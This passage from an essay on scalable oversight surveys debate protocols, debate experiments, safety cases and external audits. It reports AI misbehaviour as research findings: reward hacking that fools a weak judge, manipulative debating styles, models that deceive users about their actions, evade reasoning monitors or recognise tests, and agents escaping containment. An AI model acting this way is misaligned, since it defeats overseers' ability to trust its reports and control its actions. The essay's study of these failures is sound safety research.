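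The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last step. This is a strong assumption, because a judge who is right about 99.9% of single steps would still be wrong about roughly 1,000 of the million, and a dishonest A might need only one of those to hide its error. *Debate is efficient with your time* also finds that the judge needs to read very little of the debate, even for complex problems. This saves human time, but the judge still has to assess that small part correctly.

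### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters, unlike ones with unlimited ability, can't find every flaw in an argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a resulting problem called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that one must be wrong but neither debater can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with Barnes's example of a debate about whether a number is prime.

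Suppose the number is the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes, and A claims it is prime. A divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a divisor. One of the ten claims is false. B knows the number isn't prime, because fast tests show this without revealing a divisor, but B has no practical way to find the range that contains one. If B guesses, it has a one in ten chance of choosing that range. A then splits the chosen range into ten more, and they continue for about 1,000 rounds. B's chance of reaching the false claim at the end is about one in 10^1000.

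In this case B could show the judge the fast test. On other questions, B may have good reason to think an argument is wrong but no short proof that it is. The judge can't reject every long argument, because a correct one would look the same, with many parts and none that B could refute.

In the 2025 protocol, A, the *prover*, still splits the claim, but B, the *estimator*, gives each part a probability of being true instead of finding the false one. A then disputes an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Suppose A's argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither AI can tell which. B can give each part a 90% probability, and A can't expect to gain by disputing any of these estimates, because it doesn't know which part is false. But a conclusion that needs all ten parts is poorly supported if each has a 10% chance of being false, so A's argument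 fails even though neither AI found the mistake. If B also doubted parts that A could support, A would dispute those estimates and win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain *stability* assumptions. Roughly, small changes in the estimator's probabilities must not change the conclusion. An honest argument with 1,000 essential steps might fail this condition. If the estimator gave each step a 99.9% probability and the steps were independent, the whole argument would have only a 37% chance of being right. Nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter for alignment are stable.

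### Debates with real judges

Before 2025, experiments mostly found that debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, since they could quote the passages the judge needed. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. People who judge AI-written alignment research will often have the same information as the debaters, but may not understand it well enough.

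*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested 507 human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who heard from a single AI assigned to argue for one answer.

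The gain is encouraging, but after the debate people still got 42% of two-choice questions wrong. Across two groups that read debates, people were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, produced one of the best results, 65.3% correct. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

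Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate hadn't covered, and 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues still conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate. In panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4, some judges were instructed to hold a false belief about the topic. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, where they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong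 one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for judges who make different mistakes.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic made the judge clearly more accurate in three of five model pairings. The judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct ones about as often as before.

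In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solution less often once they had a critic's opinion, and relied on that opinion as evidence. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing, so a single critique would have been about as good and taken less work.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on a debate. Checking them requires problems with known answers. In this study, a critic could also give the judge an input on which the code failed, but on many fuzzy questions it would have no such concrete evidence to offer.

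Judges may also respond to how the debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to show which styles worked.

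The researchers kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training an AI to win debates would also select for whatever sways the judge, over far more attempts.

### Training on the verdicts

A debate can help someone judge an answer. Developers would also like to reward AIs according to the judge's verdicts, which gives both debaters a reason to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested this kind of training on mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic that tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the correct answers only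 to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near that peak for much longer.

| What the model trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
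| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers, or only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. On a question without a known answer, developers couldn't see accuracy start to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the model learned more quickly to exploit it, but adding a round in which the model answered the critic offset this.

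However, in early trials the critic started to win almost every debate, because it wrote longer and longer critiques and the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In mathematics, developers can find the right restriction by trial and error, comparing the judge's verdicts with the known answers, but they would have to guess whether the same limit worked for debates about scheming.

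The difference in ability between the judge and the debaters also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, using Elo ratings like those in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point in every eleven games. The paper then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if each trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which would then oversee the next. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame.

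These rates depend partly on how each game's rules favour one side, so debate's lead may not carry over to other tasks. But all the rates fall further when the overseen systems are stronger. Even if debate's success rate stayed at 51.7% across a second gap of the same size, and the two outcomes were independent, debate would succeed across both only about 27% of the time.

### Learning from questions with known answers

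In the other approach, generalisation, developers train an AI on questions they can grade and rely on what it learned to transfer to questions they can't, so nobody has to check the hard answers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones. The two tasks seem to require a similar understanding of models. But if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, an AI could predict their results perfectly and still design bad tests.

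Developers can't directly confirm transfer to questions whose answers they can't grade, but they can study transfer on easier questions. Suppose people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on level 1 and testing it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well at level 3. He says this doesn't work on schemers, which could behave well at level 2 but not at level 3.

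One commenter on his essay objects that the test can also fail without scheming, because an AI that learned to be right and one that learned to look right to experts may both do well at levels 1 and 2. Suppose experts answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong at level 2 and 40% at level 3, and grade the AI by their own answers.

| What the AI learned | Experts' grade at level 2 | True score at level 2 | True score at level 3 |
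|---|---|---|---|
| To give the right answer | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| To give the answer experts favour | 100% | 95% | 60% |

The experts would prefer the wrong AI. Even if the researchers knew the right answers at level 2, the two AIs would differ on only 5% of the questions. Researchers would therefore learn most from questions that experts used to get wrong but that now have known answers. They would learn little about level 3 from a test in which experts were right about nearly everything, however many questions it had.

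Language models' success on other fuzzy tasks, such as writing, doesn't settle whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement in general, though people sometimes take it as a sign that it does. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train for it fairly directly.

There are two proposed substitutes for hard questions whose answers nobody can check. The first is questions that experts can judge and novices can't. If a novice with an AI's help reaches the expert's answer, the method worked in that case. Carlsmith's example is a group of physicists who don't know string theory and try to reproduce recent results with the help of an AI that hasn't seen them. This test differs from the case developers care about, where experts have no reliable way to judge the answer either, and their mistakes may be harder to correct than ordinary ignorance.

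The second substitute is research that people finished after a model's *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends. The model can't have memorised the results, and researchers can compare its judgements with them. Few such results exist for recent models, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using older, weaker models with earlier cutoffs. People managed to answer all of these questions, though, so a method that does well on them might still fail on questions that nobody has been able to answer.

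In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. If that is right, the tasks that are easy to label may be poor substitutes for the ones that matter, and the lack of progress on them may be weak evidence about whether the methods would help with harder questions.

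Leike doesn't think this has to stop AI from automating alignment research. In several areas researchers already have a score to improve, as in Anthropic's experiments with weak-to-strong supervision. Elsewhere they could write detailed grading rules and keep refining them. An AI with poor research taste could try many more ideas than a human would, and other AIs could repeat the most interesting experiments. Alignment researchers also spend only a small part of their time on decisions that depend on taste.

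A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* answers that even work that looks crisp, such as automated red teaming, requires fuzzy judgement throughout. On this view, people couldn't pick out a few fuzzy decisions to check separately, and double-checking every choice would be impractical.

### Using checkable research to evaluate the rest

Carlsmith proposes combining both approaches. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, which people are fairly good at evaluating. They would then use a huge amount of that research to learn which kinds of debate work, how models generalise and how to read models' internal workings. Finally, they would use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research by AI.

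Using AI for conceptual research isn't necessarily circular, because developers may not need to do much of that research before building an AI that can do it. Carlsmith compares this to building an AI that does physics, which doesn't necessarily require doing a lot of physics first. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Whether such an AI is safe to use would still be partly a conceptual question, but he hopes people could answer it without much AI help.

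He suggests several experiments for the second stage. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether debate helps those people. They could ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training cutoff. They could also simulate a simple civilisation and have an AI predict its future or the effects of a new policy, then run the simulation to check the answer. AIs could design and run far more of these experiments than people could.

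As with planted hidden goals, a method that finds planted mistakes may miss natural ones. Someone who plants an error in a philosophical argument has to recognise it as an error, so the test leaves out errors that nobody recognises. Carlsmith accepts that the experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, and that they might show that even the best oversight methods are of limited use.

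One commenter on his essay asked how understanding better how models generalise would help anyone decide whether an untestable idea is a good contribution to alignment. Carlsmith's essay suggests an indirect answer. If researchers could predict when a model's good judgement carries over to new subjects, they could trust its assessment of the idea without being able to check it. But they would be relying on a scientific theory of generalisation that they could test only on subjects where they already knew what good judgement looked like.

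Another commenter asked how developers would know that an AI trained to produce checkable insights wasn't missing important ones all the time. Carlsmith replied that other fields have much the same problem, if the AI isn't deliberately holding back. Developers who ask an AI for a better network design can't be sure that it has found the best one either, but they can test what it offers. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than other research, because companies have strong incentives to solve the problems that all research shares. The commenter roughly agreed on that point.

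Someone else doubted that those incentives would help. Suppose an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises a reward if the account later holds $1 billion and a year of legal and financial checks finds nothing wrong. The owner doesn't need to evaluate any of the AI's business decisions. If companies can automate most work by rewarding results in this way, they have little reason to learn to judge hard research before the results arrive.

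Carlsmith's essay suggests that, even apart from safety, developers will want to learn how to train AIs to judge long projects early, because rewards for such projects come slowly and rarely. A drug company, for example, would save a lot of money if an AI could tell it which ideas were worth a ten-year trial. The company could eventually use the trial results to correct the AI's judgement, but developers can't count on being able to correct an AI's judgement in time for the safety arguments that matter most.

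## How much of the alignment problem can be checked?

The table lists ten alignment questions and the best available way to check each one. The last column shows whether correctness, relevance or sufficiency would still be open after that check.

| Question | Best available check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Can this prompt make the model reveal a password? | Running the prompt | Nothing, if the decision is whether to fix the flaw |
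| Does this safety theorem follow from its assumptions? | A proof assistant | Relevance, sufficiency |
| Does this small network give the same answer after any tiny change to this input? | A verification program | Sufficiency, since larger changes matter too |
| Does this training method reduce flattery on held-out questions? | Repeating the training and the test | Relevance to other questions and models, sufficiency |
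| Does this part of the network affect the model's answer? | Changing that part | Sufficiency, since other parts may matter too |
| How often will a new chatbot misbehave in ordinary use? | Replaying old conversations, then a gradual release | Relevance to new uses, sufficiency for rare failures |
| Is the model free of hidden goals? | Several kinds of audit, tested on planted goals | All three |
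| Did this training method remove a bad tendency, or only hide it? | Predictions written down before training | All three |
| Will ordinary training turn future models into schemers? | Experiments on today's models, and argument | All three |
| Is the next system safe to release? | Human judgement of all the evidence | All three |

By this count, people can check the answers to six of the ten questions, at least approximately. But the count depends on how we divide the questions. If we replaced the question about flattery with fifty questions about fifty different benchmarks, the share would rise to 93% without making anyone better at telling whether a model is safe.

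We could instead ask what share of research hours goes into work that people can check, or what share of a release decision depends on such work. The two shares can be very different. Suppose a release is safe only if four claims are true, and researchers have proved three of them. If the fourth has a 60% chance of being true, the release has at most a 60% chance of being safe, even if the three proofs took 95% of the research hours.

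### Research hours

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* lists several areas of alignment research in which people can already measure progress. Researchers can measure the performance gap recovered in scalable oversight, weak-to-strong supervision and *unsupervised elicitation*, which means getting a model to use what it knows without human labels. They can use automated audits to measure the alignment of released models, and automated red teaming to measure progress in *control*, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. One reader objected that researchers can compute the performance gap recovered without capturing the hard part of the problem.

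Leike also reports that by January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier, and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they expected the smaller teams to get at least as much done with the tools as the full teams would without them, they thought the tools made each remaining person at least 11–33% more productive. That gain is useful, but much smaller than we might expect when AI writes almost all the code.

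Decisions that depend on research taste take up little of a researcher's time, so Leike thinks people would get far more done with AI even if it never learned to make them. Suppose these decisions take 5% of the time and AI does everything else. A researcher could then direct 20 times as much research, but would spend the whole working day on decisions that nobody knows how to check reliably. The share of time these decisions take is therefore a good measure of how much labour AI can save, but not of how likely the final conclusion is to be right.

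### What a release decision depends on

Bowkis and colleagues base the decision on what they call an *overall safety assessment*, a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next AI isn't scheming. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. *Calibrated* means that if many assessments put the risk at 1%, about one in 100 of those AIs should be scheming. Nobody can check calibration directly, because there are few such systems and a successful schemer might never be found out.

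Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can measure only proxies for an advanced AI's alignment.
2. Someone has to judge what the proxies show about the AI.
3. Someone also has to judge how the results combine, since several of them may be wrong for the same reason.
4. People make systematic mistakes in both kinds of judgement, and AIs that learn from human feedback will make them too.
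5. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. In alignment, people may release a dangerous AI first.
6. An assessment can therefore look convincing and be badly wrong, even if none of the AIs that worked on it was scheming.

AI-written research could make this worse. Besides the mistakes that remain after AIs are trained for approval, they may make some that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test could see what the test is for. AIs can also produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry, and some of the arguments may be too hard for any human to follow.

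The judgements about proxies and about combining evidence seem hard to avoid. Bowkis and colleagues make a weaker case about how bad the mistakes will be, because they don't estimate how often such assessments would be wrong or by how much. They show that a release decision always depends partly on judgement. That judgement may be good enough, but nobody has a way to confirm that it is.

### Ten papers with one assumption

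Their example of ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, shows how much can depend on the way evidence combines. They give no figures, so suppose that each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong and that the conclusion is safe as long as at least one paper is right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is:

0.1^10 = one in ten billion

Now suppose that all ten papers also assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and that this theory has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, so are all ten papers. The chance that they are all wrong is then at least 5%, or 500 million times as high.

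| Evidence | Chance that all of it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Ten papers with independent errors | One in ten billion |
| Ten papers that share the assumption | About 5% |
| Twenty papers that share the assumption | About 5% |
| Ten papers that share it and one that doesn't | About 0.5% |

One paper that doesn't need the assumption is far more useful here than ten more that do. AI agents can easily write ten more papers that rely on it, so the amount of research behind an assessment is a poor measure of its strength.

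How strongly the papers support the conclusion depends on whether they support it separately or are steps in one argument. If the conclusion needs all ten papers to be right, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is wrong when their errors are independent. If the papers are always right or wrong together, that chance is 10%. Someone who combines the evidence has to know both how the papers depend on each other and how the conclusion depends on them.

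Papers can share errors because the same model wrote them, the same kind of people reviewed them, or they use the same methods and concepts. Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are. Suppose papers A and B each have a 50% chance of being wrong, independently, and C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. Then knowing whether one paper is wrong doesn't help us predict whether another is. Yet all three are wrong 25% of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent.

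The connections can also change suddenly. If a new AI learned to influence its own training (*gradient hacking*), the argument of every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it wrote its own safety case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, describes an earlier plan to make three largely independent arguments for safety, one of them based on evidence about the model's capabilities. The team had written about this idea, but Bowman now thinks it is "not that workable".

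People could try to base an assessment on a few key papers, which would make the connections simpler, but if an AI picks the papers, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI write a small number of new papers that capture what the whole body of research found. Another AI would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the new papers would be scored on how well it did. This would make the research much easier for people to read. It wouldn't remove a mistake that the original papers share, because an AI could predict their conclusions very well from new papers that repeat the mistake.

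### Pfau's exchange with Leike

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, warned in a comment on *Alignment is not solved* about related models making related mistakes, and about the many small decisions that people can't practically double-check.

Leike agreed that correlated errors are a worry. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When people notice that the models keep making the same mistake, they can change the instructions. This should work for mistakes that people can see, but it doesn't help with those that both people and AIs miss, which worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

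Leike replied that most of the small decisions arguably don't matter much. Researchers could test this by changing a random sample of an AI's choices in a finished project and counting how often the conclusion changes. If it rarely does, they could concentrate on the few choices that matter. But Leike also called the lack of progress on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of automated alignment.

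Pfau's third worry was that AIs' judgement on fuzzy questions will get worse as the AIs move beyond what humans can do. People write explanations of their proofs for other people, so today's models have good examples of how a proof and its explanation fit together. There will be fewer such examples for work that no human could have done. Leike answered that an AI only needs to reach human level and can then work out how to go further. He said developers can collect examples from human researchers for the first step.

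Pfau replied that an AI might also develop good judgement that people can't follow. Experienced scientists often have a strong sense of which projects will work but find it hard to explain. An AI that does many papers' worth of work in a week could develop this kind of intuition much faster. People would then have to either let it choose the direction of research for reasons they can't check, or insist on reasons they can check and lose much of the speed.

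When another reader asked whether developers were only treating the symptoms of misalignment, Leike said that he would be sceptical too if automated audits were the only evidence. He also relies on fixed tests, interpretability tools, researchers' own investigations and the experience of millions of users. This range of sources addresses the problem of correlated evidence better than more audits would. A model that recognises tests could distort several of these sources at once, though it would have more trouble distorting the evidence from ordinary use. However, ordinary use reveals little about what a model would do with an opportunity that users never give it.

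### Problems that leaders don't notice

Wei Dai argued in November 2025 that progress on the checkable part of alignment might even make things worse. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow a system's release while a *legible* problem, one they can understand, remains unsolved. But they may allow it once only illegible problems remain.

Suppose leaders will release a powerful AI as soon as researchers have solved the legible problems, and that one illegible problem will take six years to solve. If the legible problems take eight years, the illegible one is solved before the release. If extra work on the legible problems shortens that to four years, leaders release the AI two years before the illegible problem is solved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible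 is almost as good as solving it.

A problem can be legible without being checkable. For example, leaders can understand the question of whether a model is scheming, but nobody can verify the answer. Still, a problem with a score is easier to explain to them, and a rising score is easy to mistake for overall progress.

Commenters raised several objections:

- Leaders may not wait for legible problems either. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.
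- An argument against doing something useful because other people will respond badly deserves suspicion. Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could defend their work in the same way, since it too is harmful only if someone deploys the result unsafely.
- It is hard to assess the argument without examples of illegible problems. Dai later published a list of those he had tried to explain over the years, and said that some had become more legible.

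Dai himself raised another objection, attributing it to Paul Christiano. Researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning today's models, before they can make progress on a less legible one, such as aligning models whose work people can't evaluate. This seems the strongest objection because it doesn't depend on how leaders behave, but it applies only where progress on the less legible problem does depend on solving the legible one.

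OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Its head of safety systems, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without asking the user's permission. Both are legible problems that showed up in tests, so the decision is some evidence that leaders will wait in such cases, as Dai's argument assumes.

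OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These weaknesses make the good test results less reassuring. But OpenAI published the weaknesses, so they weren't illegible to the company, and it released the model anyway. That fits the commenters' objection better than it fits Dai's argument.

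### What OpenAI wants developers to show

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Under the definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case has to show only that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The evidence has to be correct, the scope determines where it is relevant, and the objectives determine what would be sufficient.

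In an early set of sketches, Anthropic thought it was probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system would be safe in the real world. It still wanted "a clear and checkable argument", ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because AI models keep gaining new abilities that make rigorous cases harder to write. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the technical guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines apply only to training, not to the model's use inside the company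 or by the public.

Outsiders with enough access could check some of these guidelines fairly directly. OpenAI wants developers to store records of agents' actions where nobody can later alter them, and to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. An inspector can confirm both by examining the storage and the training code. An inspector could also check a rule that training stops when a model recognises too often that it is being tested, as long as "too often" is a number and everyone agrees on how to measure it. People would still have to judge whether the number is low enough.

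Other guidelines call for evidence that can only be partial. Developers should use their own models to attack the *sandbox*, the closed environment that contains the model during training. Each successful attack reveals a gap they can close, but a failed attack doesn't show that no gaps remain. Developers should also run a live monitor that catches nearly all misaligned actions, though they can measure its success rate only on planted examples.

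The guidelines also cover how the company makes decisions. In Zvi's summary, the process includes written dissents describing in advance how the run could go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Anyone with access to the records can confirm that these people signed. Under the guidelines, the company should also give a complete account of the remaining risks, but nobody can confirm that the account is complete. Zvi doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he thinks developers should follow them anyway.

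A case for continuing a training run may still be much easier to check than a case for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. People know much more about testing network security than about testing a model's goals, so a developer can make a decision easier to check by making it depend less on those goals. But containment has limits. OpenAI's agents had already escaped it in July to attack Hugging Face, and once people use a model for real work, it needs access to what containment withheld.

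The scope of a safety case is harder to define for a general-purpose agent. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers normally draw a boundary around the system and argue that it is safe under stated conditions and for its intended use. That works well for a train on a known track. But such an agent can write new software, hire other services and take on tasks that nobody listed, so it is unclear where the system ends and which conditions the engineers should state.

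### Who judges the case

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards alongside its own safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
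2. Strong tests and red teaming do not lead the models to do so.
3. The models have not tried to do so during use inside the company.
4. If they did, the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These four reasons for confidence are closely connected. If a model could hide its reasoning, the fourth claim would be false, and the evidence for the second and third would be weaker because testers might mistake deliberate subversion for an ordinary error. Only the claim about training has substantial evidence of another kind, since Apollo can examine the training data and the records of what developers changed.

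Readers will also have to take some of the results on trust. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. This is far better than relying on the word of the AI or the company alone, but someone who reads only the published report can't repeat the check.

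Outside auditors may not help much if nobody knows how to make a good safety case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises proposals that would require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe, or halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover argues that we don't know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. On this view, auditors would have to judge confusing arguments without clear principles, under heavy pressure to let the company continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises a related worry that people assigned to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't.

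Westover's objection is convincing for a decision to release a very capable model, because that decision depends so much on the model's goals. It is less convincing for a narrower decision that auditors can base on tests of a sandbox. Developers also wouldn't necessarily do better without a written case, because they would make the same judgements and others would have nothing to criticise.

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and exceed each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests basing common benchmarks partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the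 model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Outsiders could check a model's perplexity on an agreed set of texts in an afternoon, so developers would have little room to dispute whether the model had reached a limit. It would be much easier for them to dispute whether its monitoring was reliable, because no one can count misbehaviour that hasn't been found.
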